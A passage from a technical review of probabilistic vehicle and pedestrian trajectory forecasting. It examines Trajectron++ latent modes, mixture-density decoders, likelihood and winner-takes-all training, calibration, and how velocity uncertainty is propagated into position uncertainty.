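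These calculations are for idealised scenes and do not give the size of the error in a trained network. They show that calibrated mode probabilities do not maximise the Trajectron++ objective, even with unlimited data. Dropping the extra term removes one of the two distortions. *Evaluating Generative Vehicle Trajectory Models for Traffic Intersection Dynamics* (2025) drops it from a model of the same family and keeps only β.

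Errors of this kind are also hard to notice in the usual scores. If the true probability of a turn is 0.3 and the model gives 0.2, the average negative log-likelihood rises by only 0.03. If the model gives 0.1, it rises by 0.15.

### How many values the model uses

Nobody knows in advance how many kinds of future a dataset contains. Ivanovic and colleagues advise starting with more values of the latent variable than needed and letting training give the redundant ones very low probabilities. In their models, only a few of the 25 values have significant probability at any one time, such as those for moving straight, turning left, turning right and stopping.

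A softmax cannot output zero, so unused values of z always keep a small probability. If 20 of them have 0.25 per cent each, together they take 5 per cent of the forecast. This lowers the log-likelihood by only 0.05, so there is little pressure to remove them. The decoder has also had almost no training on these values in that kind of scene, because q gave them hardly any weight there. *IntTrajSim* (2025), another intersection model, also draws z from q during training and from the prior network during testing. When the prior network gives a value more weight than q did, the decoder will more often have to predict from a value it was poorly trained on.

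In *Evidential Sparsification of Multimodal Latent Spaces in Conditional Variational Autoencoders*, Itkina, Ivanovic and colleagues (2020) prune such values after training. Their method treats a value's score from the prior network as evidence for that value if it is above the average across all values, and as evidence against it if it is below. The method removes every value that has no evidence for it, as long as some other value has none against it, and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to one. According to *Evidential Softmax for Sparse Multimodal Distributions in Deep Generative Models* (2021), which builds on this work, the approach is attractive because it can distinguish conflicting evidence from a lack of evidence, which an ordinary softmax cannot do.

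The first test of the pruning method used a task with a known answer. A small CVAE with ten values of z had to draw either an even or an odd digit, so pruning should keep five values in each case. The softmax left noticeable probability on wrong digits. After pruning, the only mistake was a 9 among the even digits. Sparsemax, a rival method, wrongly removed the 1 and the 3 from the odd digits.

They then pruned the latent values of a trained Trajectron++ model on 203 examples from the ETH pedestrian data. Between 2 and 12 of the 25 values remained for each example, and exactly 6 remained in 51.7 per cent of the examples.

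| Score (lower is better) | Softmax | Evidential pruning | Sparsemax |
|---|---|---|---|
| NLL, sampling from all remaining values | 4.698 | 4.686 | 4.698 |
| NLL, best of the five likeliest values | 3.951 | 3.862 | 4.360 |
| Final error in metres, best of the five likeliest | 0.757 | 0.753 | 0.802 |

The negative log-likelihoods have margins of error above ±0.4, so the small gains from pruning could easily be noise. More importantly, discarding half or more of the values did not measurably hurt the average scores.

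This is weak reassurance for a planner that has to handle rare events. A future with a probability of 1 per cent would turn up about twice in 203 examples. The cut-off can also be fairly high. With K values it can reach 1/K, which is 4 per cent for 25 values, and the combined probability of several values below it may be much higher. Itkina and colleagues state that they offer no theoretical safety guarantee for the removed values. They tested only on pedestrians, so vehicles may well need a different number of values.

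### Collapse and near-duplicates

In the extreme case, the model stops using z. *Lagging Inference Networks and Posterior Collapse in Variational Autoencoders* (2019) describes this posterior collapse as a local optimum in which q and the true posterior both equal the prior, so the path gives no information about z. *Posterior Collapse and Latent Variable Non-identifiability* (2023) proves that the posterior collapses exactly when the likelihood is the same for every value of z. In a trajectory model, all 25 Gaussians would then coincide, reducing the mixture to a single Gaussian.

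Zhao and colleagues explain why training may allow this collapse. If the decoder is flexible enough to fit the data without z, ignoring z does not worsen the training objective, and collapse can even be a global optimum. The Trajectron++ decoder is not that flexible, because it returns one Gaussian per time step for each value of z. Suppose both futures at the junction have a standard deviation of 2 m along the line joining their end points. A model that ignores z has to cover both with one wide Gaussian, which lowers the average log-likelihood by about 1.0, so training strongly favours keeping the two modes separate.

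The network has less incentive to use z when the past already determines most of the future. In *Beyond Vanilla Variational Autoencoders*, Dang, Tran and colleagues (2023) prove that correlation between input and output is one cause of collapse in linear CVAEs, and their experiments suggest that the same holds for nonlinear ones. This correlation is high when a car keeps its lane on a motorway. In most such scenes z has nothing to explain, and during training they can outweigh the occasional lane change.

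The mutual-information term is meant to prevent collapse, but the version in Trajectron++ protects against it less well than the original in InfoVAE. The original measures the mutual information between z and the data that the decoder has to reproduce, whereas Trajectron++ measures it between z and the past. A latent variable that only recorded the car's present speed would score well on the Trajectron++ term without separating any manoeuvres. Zhao and colleagues also recommend α = 0 for simple decoders and α = 1 only for complex ones.

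Near-duplicate modes are a milder but probably more common problem. Chen, Ivanovic and Pavone (2022), in *ScePT*, report that CVAEs with a discrete z are prone to predicting similar paths for different values of z. They trace this to their model's training loss, a sum of squared errors weighted by q. If q gives two values similar weight, both predicted paths are pulled towards the same average, and once they coincide the loss no longer favours either value. They instead use a tunable risk measure to set the modes' weights during training, so that the modes do not all learn from the same average.

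Duplicate modes don't change the total density, since two identical Gaussians with weights of 0.15 are the same as one with 0.3, but they cause problems when only the most likely mode is used. Suppose three nearly identical values of z represent "straight", with probabilities of about 0.23 each, and one value represents "right", with a probability of 0.3. The most likely value of z is then the right turn, although the car is more than twice as likely to go straight. Trajectron++ has two output settings that start by picking the most likely z, and Salzmann and colleagues used one of them to produce the displacement errors they compare with those of other single-path methods.

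### Values without names

Each value of z may correspond to a manoeuvre, but Ivanovic and colleagues warn that such a meaning is "by no means guaranteed". Tang and Salakhutdinov say that their model learns meaningful modes without labels, and Salzmann and colleagues suggest sampling paths for each value to see which behaviour it represents.

The training objective does not require each latent value to correspond to one manoeuvre. Swapping the labels of two values throughout the model leaves every forecast unchanged. A value may represent part of a manoeuvre, such as turning right slowly, or two manoeuvres if one wide Gaussian can cover both. Because the decoder also receives $e_x$, the same value can represent a right turn at a junction and braking on a motorway.

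A mode probability such as "z = 7 has probability 0.3" cannot be compared with any observed frequency, because no recording contains a value of z. Recordings do show how often cars turn right, so they can be used to test a prediction such as "the car turns right with probability 0.3". To get that number from the model, one has to add up the probability that every value of z places on paths into the side street, including the tails of modes that mostly go elsewhere.

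### Discrete or continuous

Many trajectory models use a continuous z instead. *Multi-modal anticipation of stochastic trajectories in a dynamic environment* (Dulian and Murray, 2021) draws z from the same standard normal distribution for every scene, and its decoder turns each draw into one vehicle path. The model can produce any number of different paths, but it has no explicit mode probabilities. For right turns to make up 30 per cent of the paths, the decoder has to map 30 per cent of the normal distribution to them, say every draw above 0.52. A neural network is a continuous function, so draws close to that boundary give paths between a right turn and the other manoeuvre, and some of those paths end on the pavement.

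Dulian and Murray also train with a best-of-N loss, as Social GAN does. This loss makes the predicted share of each mode differ from its true frequency.

Likelihoods are also harder to compute with continuous latent variables. Tang and Salakhutdinov note that models with one at every time step need about 50 samples for a reasonably tight bound, even with an improved estimator. With a discrete variable that takes K values, the exact likelihood requires K evaluations of the decoder. Chen and colleagues note that random sampling can also make the forecast jump from one moment to the next while the scene hardly changes, but they consider continuous latent variables more expressive and less likely to produce duplicate modes. Ivanovic and colleagues found discrete ones more effective in their own work.

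The lane-graph model of Deo and colleagues combines a discrete choice of route, made step by step along the graph, with a continuous latent variable z that accounts for speed and acceleration, which vary smoothly. This fits driving well, since braking varies by degree but a car either takes a side street or doesn't. Many of the sampled paths are nearly identical, so the model clusters them and returns the cluster centres. The route probabilities are trained with a likelihood loss, which rewards correct frequencies, but the final paths are trained with a best-of-K loss, which does not.

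### One latent variable per road user

Trajectron++ gives each road user its own z and its own mixture. Neighbours influence the forecast through $e_x$, but the model draws z independently for each road user given the scene.

Suppose two cars approach a narrow stretch of road from opposite ends, and in half of such encounters one car goes first, in the other half the other. The correct forecast for each car is "go" with probability 0.5 and "wait" with 0.5, and both forecasts can be perfectly calibrated. Drawing a future for each car separately gives:

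| | Second car goes | Second car waits |
|---|---|---|
| First car goes | 0.25 (in reality 0) | 0.25 (in reality 0.5) |
| First car waits | 0.25 (in reality 0.5) | 0.25 (in reality 0) |

A quarter of the sampled futures end in a head-on collision, and in another quarter both cars wait for each other. Checking each car's predictions separately cannot reveal this, because the error is only in how they are combined.

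A single latent variable for the whole scene could coordinate the vehicles' manoeuvres, but it would need a value for every combination of them. With 25 values per vehicle, two cars have 625 joint modes and four have 390,625. Tang and Salakhutdinov instead keep a separate z for each vehicle and, after every predicted step, give each vehicle's decoder the predicted positions of the others. On the narrow road, "go" may still be sampled for both cars, but one car's decoder can then predict that it brakes as the other approaches.

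Chen and colleagues model the joint probabilities directly. They divide the scene into small groups of road users and give each combination of values in a group the score

$$\sum_i f_i(x_i, z_i) + \sum_{i,j} f_{ij}(x_i, x_j, z_i, z_j),$$

which a softmax over all combinations turns into probabilities. The functions f are small networks. The pairwise terms can give "both go" a very low score, which no choice of separate probabilities can do without also making "go" unlikely for each car. To form the groups, Chen and colleagues extend every road user's path at constant velocity and look at how close two of them will come, so a fast car approaching from far behind counts as a neighbour early on. Training also includes a penalty for predicted collisions.

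The number of combinations still grows exponentially with group size, but Chen and colleagues found that fewer than ten usually hold most of the probability. When there are too many to decode during training, they keep the most likely ones plus a random selection of the others, and rescale the probabilities. They also cap the size of the groups, because accuracy falls when the joint latent space becomes too large. In dense traffic, some cars that affect each other therefore end up in different groups, and the model again samples their futures independently.

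## The Gaussian-mixture decoder and its training loss

The decoder turns the scene vector $e_x$ and one value of z into a forecast. In Trajectron++ it is a gated recurrent unit (GRU), a recurrent network similar to the LSTM but simpler, with 128 hidden units. It runs once for every future time step, and each run returns five numbers: two means, two standard deviations and a correlation. For a vehicle, they describe its turning rate ω and its acceleration a over that step:

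$$\mu_u = \begin{bmatrix}\mu_\omega\\ \mu_a\end{bmatrix}, \qquad \Sigma_u = \begin{bmatrix}\sigma_\omega^2 & \rho\,\sigma_\omega\sigma_a\\ \rho\,\sigma_\omega\sigma_a & \sigma_a^2\end{bmatrix}.$$

For a pedestrian, the two quantities are velocities. Integration then converts the Gaussians over controls into Gaussians over positions.

The correlation ρ can represent, for instance, a tendency for drivers who turn more sharply to also brake harder. A network's raw outputs can be any number, but σ must be positive and ρ must lie between −1 and 1, so implementations usually apply an exponential to get σ and a hyperbolic tangent to get ρ.

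With six time steps, one value of z yields 30 numbers and all 25 values yield 750. The prior network's probabilities for z become the mixture weights. These weights are the same at every time step because each value of z represents a whole future. For example, if "right turn" has a probability of 0.3, its weight is 0.3 at all six steps.

Earlier models in the family had a second mixture inside each step. In their CVAE tutorial, Ivanovic and colleagues describe a decoder that returns a Gaussian mixture at each step, draws one sample from it and feeds that sample into the next step. Such a decoder can only produce randomly sampled paths. With a single Gaussian per step, the model can instead carry the mean and variance forward, so the forecast can still be written as a formula.

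### Four forms of output

Salzmann and colleagues offer four ways to use the same trained model, and each leaves out something different.

| Output | What it returns | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Most likely | The likeliest path for the likeliest z | All uncertainty |
| z mode | Random paths for the likeliest z | Every other manoeuvre |
| Full | Random paths, with z drawn according to its probability | Exact probabilities, and most rare futures |
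| Distribution | Weights, means and covariances | How errors at different times are related |

At the example junction, the z-mode output contains only paths that go straight. A region that holds 95 per cent of those paths would contain the real car about two times in three, even if every number in the model were correct.

"Most likely" is also ambiguous. Suppose "straight" has a weight of 0.7 and a standard deviation of 3 m in each direction, and "right" has a weight of 0.3 and a standard deviation of 1 m. The mixture's density then peaks at 0.048 per square metre in the side street and 0.012 on the road ahead. Trajectron++ picks the most likely z first, so it would return the road ahead, whereas a planner that uses the peak of the whole mixture would return the side street.

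Randomly sampled paths keep all the manoeuvres, but converting them back into a density blurs the forecast. To compute negative log-likelihoods (NLLs), Salzmann and colleagues drew 2,000 paths per model and fitted a kernel density estimate, which places a small bump on each sampled point. Scott's rule, a common default, sets the width of the bumps from the spread of all the points together. At the junction, the two end points are 21.6 m apart, so this rule would increase a standard deviation of 2 m within each manoeuvre to about 3.5 m. The NLL would then be calculated for a wider forecast than the one the decoder produced.

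The distribution output avoids sampling error, but it gives a separate position Gaussian for each step. A car that is further along than expected after two seconds is probably still further along after three, and separate Gaussians do not include this correlation. When a planner calculates a 5 per cent chance of collision at each of six steps, the overall chance is 5 per cent if the same futures are dangerous at every step, but 26 per cent if the steps are independent. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* (2026) describes a pedestrian forecaster that includes the correlations between steps by using one covariance matrix per mode for the whole path. For 12 steps that matrix has 300 distinct entries, compared with a total of 36 for separate matrices at each step.

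### The Gaussian loss

Training adjusts the network to lower the NLL of the recorded paths. For one coordinate with true value y,

$$-\log \mathcal{N}(y;\mu,\sigma^2) = \log\sigma + \frac{(y-\mu)^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac12\log 2\pi.$$

The first term falls as the forecast gets narrower, and the second rises as the error grows relative to σ. For two coordinates with $d_i = (y_i-\mu_i)/\sigma_i$, the loss is

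$$\log\!\big(2\pi\sigma_1\sigma_2\sqrt{1-\rho^2}\big) + \frac{d_1^2 - 2\rho\, d_1 d_2 + d_2^2}{2(1-\rho^2)}.$$

For an error of 1 m in one coordinate, the loss is 1.42 at σ = 1 m, 1.74 at σ = 2 m, 2.23 at σ = 0.5 m and 48.6 at σ = 0.1 m. A forecast that is too narrow therefore has a higher loss than one that is too wide by the same factor. Over many examples that share one σ, the loss is lowest when σ² equals the average squared error.

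For a mixture of K paths, the loss becomes

$$-\log \sum_{k=1}^{K} \pi_k \prod_{t=1}^{T} \mathcal{N}(y_t;\mu_{k,t},\Sigma_{k,t}),$$

where $\pi_k$ is the weight of path k. Trajectron++ maximises the lower bound on the likelihood instead, which weights each value's log-density by q. The Gaussian term inside it is the same.

### Whether the loss favours overconfidence

Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues (2021) argue in *Propagating State Uncertainty Through Trajectory Forecasting* that maximising log-probability "encourages overconfidence", because the score is best when the forecast lies exactly on the true position with an infinitely small spread. They call this a general downside of the loss and add a term to counteract it.

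They are right about a single known outcome, but a forecaster has to choose σ before the outcome is known. If the errors have a standard deviation of s, the expected loss is

$$\log\sigma + \frac{s^2}{2\sigma^2} + \tfrac12\log 2\pi,$$

which is lowest at σ = s and grows without limit as σ approaches zero. The same holds for any true distribution p and forecast f, because the expected loss is the entropy of p plus $D_{\mathrm{KL}}(p\,\|\,f)$. The entropy does not depend on the forecast, and the divergence is zero only when f equals p.

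Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, call a score strictly proper if only the true distribution gets the best expected score. Higher scores are better in their convention, but *Proper scoring rules for estimation* (2025) says that most recent work treats lower scores as better. The property also matters when people make the forecasts. *Scoring Rules* notes that all scores on Metaculus, a forecasting website, are types of log score, which gives forecasters an incentive to report what they believe.

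This guarantee concerns the average over every future that could follow a given input. A training set usually contains only one future per scene, because no two scenes are alike. A network flexible enough to recognise individual scenes can put a very narrow Gaussian on each recorded position, and the training loss then falls without limit. The spike argument is therefore correct about the training loss but wrong about the expected loss. This distinction matters because more data, a smaller network or stopping when the loss on held-out scenes starts to rise would all help against overfitting, but would not fix a loss that favoured narrow forecasts in expectation.

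Suppose a network learns σ = 0.5 m, matching the standard deviation of its errors on the training data, but its errors on new scenes have a standard deviation of 1 m. Its nominal 95 per cent interval, 0.98 m either side of the mean, then contains the car only 67 per cent of the time. If this happens in both coordinates, the 95 per cent ellipse contains the car only 53 per cent of the time. The average loss per coordinate rises from 0.73 in training to 2.23 on the new scenes. A σ of 1 m would have given 1.42 on those scenes. The loss therefore penalises the overconfidence when it is measured on data the network has not seen.

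A distribution of the wrong shape causes a different error, even with unlimited data. If the true errors follow a Laplace distribution, which has a sharper peak and heavier tails, the best-fitting Gaussian still has the right standard deviation. Its one-sigma interval is underconfident, because it contains 76 per cent of outcomes instead of 68. Its three-sigma interval is overconfident, because 1.4 per cent of outcomes fall outside it, five times as many as the Gaussian predicts. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* (2026) states that models trained with this loss are prone to both over- and underconfidence.

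Noisy inputs are another likely cause. Salzmann and colleagues report an average NLL of −4.26 one second ahead on nuScenes, which corresponds to a typical density of 71 per square metre. A circular Gaussian can only reach that density if its standard deviation is below 5 cm. Forecasts that narrow may suit hand-labelled tracks, but Salzmann and colleagues attribute errors of 22 to 24 cm to a live detector and tracker. A model trained only on clean tracks would not learn to allow for these errors.

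Ivanovic and colleagues also report that giving the model the covariance of each tracked state as an extra input did not widen its forecasts, which they attribute to the loss. For the pedestrian data and the main nuScenes test, however, they computed the covariances by running a Kalman filter, a standard tracking method, over the recorded positions. A large covariance therefore may not have meant a large error in the input. If it didn't, log-likelihood training should lead the model to ignore the covariance.

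The predicted distributions in their results are not always too narrow either. In a simulation of charged particles, the coverage of Trajectron++ was 4 percentage points above the ideal at 0.2 seconds and 17 points below it at 0.8 seconds. On nuScenes, the overconfidence was greatest at the shortest horizon, so the causes probably differ between datasets.

### Collapsing components

Mixtures can overfit more easily than single Gaussians. When a single Gaussian has to cover many examples, shrinking it onto one of them makes the loss on the others grow without limit. In a mixture, one component can shrink onto a single example while the other components cover the rest, so the loss has no lower bound.

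Very small variances can also be correct. If a parked car's recorded position never changes, the best σ is zero. Each time the model halves both standard deviations for such a car, the loss at that step falls by 1.39. If three in ten recorded vehicles are parked, the average loss falls by 0.42, even if the forecasts for moving cars don't improve. A lower average NLL is therefore weak evidence of better uncertainty unless the stationary vehicles are scored separately.

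*AeroCast* (2026), a mixture-density forecaster for flying obstacles, sets a floor on σ that matches the sensor's noise level. With a floor of 10 cm, for instance, the two-dimensional loss cannot fall below −2.77 per step. The floor prevents training from shrinking σ any further, but it cannot correct a σ that is above the floor but still too small.

On pedestrian data, Ivanovic and colleagues saw several very narrow Trajectron++ components with roughly equal positions and weights. They suggest that the model was using z to represent spread that the Gaussians would normally represent. A row of narrow components can approximate a wide distribution, but it may leave gaps that a planner could mistake for free space. If two equal components are 1 m apart and each has a standard deviation of 10 cm, the density midway between them is less than a hundred-thousandth of its peak.

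### Winner-takes-all training

Most current forecasters do not train on the full mixture loss. Wu, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Training & Inference for Forecasting*, explain that gradient descent on it often makes the predicted paths nearly identical. Winner-takes-all training prevents this by finding the predicted path closest to the true one, $k^*$, and updating only that path:

$$-\log \pi_{k^*} - \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log \mathcal{N}(y_t;\mu_{k^*,t},\Sigma_{k^*,t}).$$

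Wu and colleagues show that the best position for each path is then the average of the true paths assigned to it. K-means, which divides points into a fixed number of clusters, places its cluster centres the same way. The weight $\pi_k$ becomes the share of true paths that are closest to path k. With 64 paths and only a few real manoeuvres, training splits each manoeuvre among many paths, so even a common manoeuvre can be represented entirely by low-probability paths.

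Dividing the cars between components also affects the predicted spread. If errors along the road follow a Gaussian with a standard deviation of 1 m, and one component gets all the cars ahead of the mean while the other gets all those behind it, the components have means of +0.8 and −0.8 m, each with a standard deviation of 0.6 m. Together they have the right variance, but they put only 2.7 per cent of the probability more than 1.96 m from the overall mean, where 5 per cent of the cars are. If a planner keeps only one component, that component's 95 per cent interval contains the car 63 per cent of the time.

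Planners often keep only a few predicted paths, because evaluating 64 for every road user takes too long. Wu and colleagues compared ways of reducing 64 paths to five on nuScenes, using the models Wayformer, MTR-e2e and EMP. The table gives the final error of the best of the five paths, in metres.

| Model | Five likeliest paths | 64 paths merged into five | Trained with five paths |
|---|---|---|---|
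| Wayformer | 8.29 | 3.05 | 2.98 |
| MTR-e2e | 5.37 | 2.85 | 2.94 |
| EMP | 4.86 | 2.53 | 2.45 |

The merging step groups paths with nearby end points and averages the paths in each group, weighted by probability. The poor results for the five most likely paths could occur even with correct probabilities, because all five could be variations of one manoeuvre. But skipping paths that ended within 1.2 m of a more likely one only reduced Wayformer's error to 7.02 m.

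Wu and colleagues then corrected the probabilities without changing the paths. For each training example, they computed the posterior probability of each path, as Tang and Salakhutdinov do for z, and retrained the part of the network that outputs $\pi_k$ to match these probabilities instead of the single winning path. This is one step of expectation-maximisation. Wayformer's error with the five most likely paths fell from 8.29 to 5.70 m on nuScenes. On the Waymo data it fell only from 10.99 to 10.37 m, and the share of scenes in which all five paths missed rose from 70 to 76 per cent.

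The average NLL of the five-path mixture on nuScenes fell from 4,404 to 1,796 for Wayformer and from 519 to 354 for MTR-e2e. These scores are still very poor. Averaged over 60 time steps, 1,796 is about 30 per step, roughly the loss from an error of eight standard deviations. The new weights rank the paths better, but the Gaussians around the five remaining paths are far too narrow to cover what the other 59 covered.

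Knoche, de Geus and Leibe (2026) tested in *Towards Metric-Agnostic Trajectory Forecasting* whether training on the full likelihood works after all. They retrained DONUT, a transformer with Laplace components, on the Waymo data in three ways. To judge each predicted distribution, they drew 3,000 end points from it and chose the six positions that minimize the expected distance from an end point to the nearest position. If the distribution is right, no other six positions should do better on average.

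| Training loss | minFDE of the model's own six paths | minFDE of the six chosen positions |
|---|---|---|
| Winner-takes-all | 1.052 m | 1.082 m |
| Full likelihood, one weight per path | 1.087 m | 1.037 m |
| Full likelihood, new weights at each step | 1.224 m | 1.020 m |

Relying on the predicted distribution made the result worse with winner-takes-all training, which suggests that the distribution was miscalibrated. Relying on it improved the result with either likelihood loss, so the collapse that Wu and colleagues warn about is not inevitable. The test does not show the direction of the miscalibration, though, and Knoche and colleagues give no coverage figures.

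Giving each time step its own weights produced the best end points, but a component then no longer represents a single path. The forecast may give a right turn a probability of 0.3 at three seconds and 0.35 at four, without indicating which futures at three seconds lead to which at four. Knoche and colleagues also found in preliminary experiments that this version tends to overfit on Argoverse 2, another driving dataset.

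### Gaussian or Laplace components

A Laplace component replaces the squared error in the exponent with the absolute error, so one large miss affects the loss much less. At ten standard deviations, the error term is 50 for a Gaussian and about 14 for a Laplace. Gulzar and colleagues use Laplace components with winner-takes-all training in GC-GAT, partly because they expect this to reduce mode collapse.

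Knoche and colleagues report that plain Gaussians performed poorly in preliminary tests. They therefore compared Laplace components with the generalised Gaussian, whose density is proportional to

$$\exp\!\left(-\left|\frac{y-\mu}{\alpha}\right|^{\beta}\right).$$

The network also outputs the generalised Gaussian's shape parameter β, which gives a Laplace distribution at β = 1 and a Gaussian at β = 2. The comparison also included a blend of five Gaussians with the same mean and different widths. With weights that change at each step, the generalised Gaussian did best by a narrow margin, with a minFDE of 1.010 m compared with 1.020 m for Laplace and 1.022 m for the blend. With one weight per path, it did worst of the three, at 1.048 m. The case for flexible tails over plain Gaussians is therefore stronger than the case for any particular alternative.

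The direction of the components may matter more. QCNet, a model that Knoche and colleagues also tested, aligns its Laplace components with the car's last observed heading. On a bend, the car's later motion no longer follows those axes. Knoche and colleagues believe that QCNet compensates by making its distributions wider and rounder, which spreads probability across the road. When they chose six positions from the distribution of one version of QCNet, that version's minFDE rose from 1.34 to 2.96 m.

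### Training on the best of several paths

Some forecasters, such as Social GAN, train with a best-of-N loss instead of a density-based loss. Thiede and Brahma (2019) prove in *Analyzing the Variety Loss in the Context of Probabilistic Trajectory Prediction* that minimizing this loss yields approximately the square root of the true density, rescaled to integrate to one.

Taking the square root makes a distribution flatter. A Gaussian remains a Gaussian, but its standard deviation grows by 41 per cent, so its 95 per cent interval contains 99.4 per cent of outcomes. At the junction, if both manoeuvres have the same spread, the probability of a right turn rises from 0.30 to 0.40. This makes the rarer future appear too often, as does the best-of-20 score, but the distortion is smaller than the nearly even split that score favours when each manoeuvre is a single exact path.

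This distortion may be useful to a designer who wants varied samples. But a planner that treats the share of samples turning right as a probability will be too cautious about the turn and not cautious enough about the car going straight. The distortion has a known form, so it can be corrected, and Thiede and Brahma report better log-likelihoods after doing so.

### Mixture decoders in 2025 and 2026

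Trajectron++ combined a CVAE with a mixture output, and the mixture output is now the more common of the two. Knoche and colleagues list variational autoencoders under earlier work and say that most current models predict a fixed number of futures, often as the modes of a Gaussian or Laplace mixture. Wu and colleagues call Gaussian mixtures a de facto standard. In these models, a fixed set of K predicted paths replaces z, and the network scores the paths directly, without a second network that takes the true future as input during training.

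On the nuScenes leaderboard, GC-GAT has an average error of 1.19 m for the best of five paths, compared with 1.88 m for Trajectron++. GC-GAT still adds random latent noise to vary how far along the road a car gets, but it takes its mode probabilities from the Laplace mixture.

Knoche and colleagues compare their retrained model, DONUT-NLL, with other leading forecasters on Waymo's test data, where models forecast eight seconds ahead. IMPACT and TrajFlow output Gaussian mixtures, which TrajFlow generates by flow matching, a method closely related to diffusion. ModeSeq outputs a Laplace mixture. DriveGPT selects from a fixed set of short movements at each step, as a language model selects words.

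| Model | Soft mAP (higher is better) | Miss rate | minFDE |
|---|---|---|---|
| DONUT-NLL, positions chosen for soft mAP | 0.502 | 9.0% | 1.33 m |
| DONUT-NLL, positions chosen for distance | 0.165 | 12.0% | 1.03 m |
| IMPACT, several models combined | 0.480 | 10.9% | 1.13 m |
| TrajFlow | 0.471 | 11.6% | 1.17 m |
| ModeSeq | 0.449 | 12.4% | 1.08 m |
| DriveGPT | 0.380 | 12.4% | 1.06 m |

None of these scores measures calibration. Soft mAP, the benchmark's main score, is higher when a model gives correct paths more confidence than wrong ones. It depends only on the order of the confidences, so halving all of them would not change it. The two DONUT-NLL rows come from the same predicted distribution, yet their soft mAP differs by a factor of three.

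Predicting several road users together remains much harder. *Mode-as-Sequence* (2026) reproduces a 2025 snapshot of Waymo's interaction benchmark, in which BeTop, a combination of models, has a minFDE of 2.28 m and a soft mAP of 0.257.

Newer work still adjusts the mixture. *Context-aware Attention-based Gaussian Mixture Models for Vehicular Trajectory Prediction* (2026) tests an explicit Gaussian mixture on nuScenes and Argoverse 2, and reports a trade-off between the number of components and how well the model generalises. Diffusion forecasters, which turn random noise into a path over many small steps, can produce varied paths without a mixture. Some still output one, including *DD-MDN* (2026), which forecasts people's paths and calibrates its own uncertainty.

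Calibration is reported less thoroughly than accuracy. AeroCast's review of earlier work finds that the probabilities from most multimodal forecasters are evaluated only indirectly, through best-of-K errors or measures of diversity. *DD-MDN* describes the same gap in research on human movement. *Control-Ready Uncertainty for Trajectory Diffusion* states that its raw covariances are not guaranteed to be calibrated and rescales them using a held-out tenth of the data. *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* (2026) goes further and measures both NLL and expected calibration error on the Gaussians before any correction. If measured after correction, the calibration error would mostly reflect the correction rather than the decoder.

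## From velocities and controls to positions

The decoder's Gaussians describe how a road user moves during each time step, but a planner needs to know where that road user will be. Adding up the predicted motion gives the mean path. The usual formula for adding up the uncertainty assumes that the error in one step is unrelated to the error in the next. But drivers who are faster than expected tend to stay that way, so a model can predict the right spread in velocity and still greatly underestimate the spread in position.

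### Why models predict motion first

Velocities make smoother targets than positions. A car at 8 metres per second travels 32 m in 4 seconds while its speed may hardly change, so a network that simply repeats the last speed already gives a reasonable forecast. Mészáros, Schumann and colleagues (2023), in *TrajFlow*, convert each path into displacements from one step to the next before encoding it, because earlier work had found displacements more useful for forecasting. (Their model is unrelated to the later flow-matching forecaster of the same name.)

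Predicting velocities or controls also ties the forecast to the car's last observed position, because the predicted path is computed starting from that point. A network that outputs positions directly can place the car half a metre to the side at the first step.

For vehicles, a third reason is that cars cannot slide sideways, but a Gaussian over positions can assign probability to sideways movement as easily as to forward movement. If the network predicts acceleration and turning rate instead, a motion model can convert them into paths that always follow the car's heading. *Deep Stochastic Kinematic Models for Probabilistic Motion Forecasting in Traffic* (2024) adds that these quantities are easier to interpret, since they resemble a driver's use of the steering wheel and pedals.

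All of this relies on an accurate starting state. Salzmann and colleagues treat the predicted controls as the only source of uncertainty, so they set the covariance of the starting state to zero. But a tracker has to estimate speed and heading from noisy positions. If two positions half a second apart each have an error of 10 cm in each direction, the velocity computed from them has an error of 0.28 m/s in each direction. Over 4 seconds, this produces a position error of 1.1 m in each direction, unless the network learns to compensate.

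*Learning to Predict Vehicle Trajectories with Model-based Planning* (2021) describes PRIME, a forecaster that builds its paths from a vehicle model. The paper examines cases from the Argoverse dataset in which even the best of six paths ended more than 2 m from the vehicle's true final position. Most of these failures occurred either because oscillations in the recorded positions led to wrong estimates of heading or speed, or because the vehicle had a wide range of possible futures at high speed.

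### Adding up velocities

For pedestrians, Trajectron++ uses the simplest motion model, the single integrator, in which the control u is the velocity:

$$p_{t+1} = p_t + \Delta t\, u_t.$$

Here $\Delta t$ is the length of a time step. The mean position follows by putting the mean velocity into the same equation:

$$\mu_{p,t+1} = \mu_{p,t} + \Delta t\,\mu_{u,t}.$$

The covariance of a sum has three parts, one from each term and one from the relation between them:

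$$\Sigma_{p,t+1} = \Sigma_{p,t} + \Delta t^2\,\Sigma_{u,t} + \Delta t\,(C_t + C_t^{\top}), \qquad C_t = \mathrm{Cov}(p_t, u_t).$$

The position $p_t$ is itself the sum of all earlier velocities. $C_t$ is therefore zero if the velocity error in this step is uncorrelated with the errors in earlier steps. The formula that Salzmann and colleagues use leaves $C_t$ out:

$$\Sigma_{p,t+1} = \Sigma_{p,t} + \Delta t^2\,\Sigma_{u,t}.$$

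With half-second steps and a velocity standard deviation of 1 m/s, each step adds 0.25 m² to the position variance in each direction. After eight steps, or 4 seconds, the variance is 2 m² and the standard deviation is 1.41 m.

Now let the errors persist. If the correlation between successive velocity errors is ρ, and the correlation between errors k steps apart is $\rho^k$, the variance after n steps is

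$$\Delta t^2 \sigma^2 \left[\, n + 2\sum_{k=1}^{n-1} (n-k)\,\rho^k \right].$$

For ρ = 0.8 the bracket is 38.7 instead of 8. In the extreme case the velocity error never changes. For example, a driver who prefers to go 1 m/s faster than the forecast will be 4 m from the predicted position after 4 seconds. The table compares the three cases. Its last column gives the share of cars inside a circle with a radius of 3.46 m, which would contain 95 per cent of them if the simple formula were correct.

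| Velocity errors | Standard deviation after 4 s | Share inside the "95%" circle |
|---|---|---|
| Independent at each step | 1.41 m | 95% |
| Correlation of 0.8 between steps | 3.11 m | 46% |
| Constant | 4.00 m | 31% |

In all three rows, the velocity forecast has the correct mean and standard deviation at every step, so testing only the velocities would reveal no problem.

The independence assumption also makes the position spread depend on the sampling rate, even though sampling more often does not make drivers more predictable. With steps of 0.1 seconds instead of 0.5, the same standard deviation of 1 m/s gives a position spread of only 0.63 m after 4 seconds, because more independent errors cancel out.

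### How far the latent variable helps

The latent variable z can restore some of the persistence. Trajectron++ uses one value of z for the whole path, so if that value represents "faster than average", the car stays faster at every step. Only the differences within a mode are still treated as independent.

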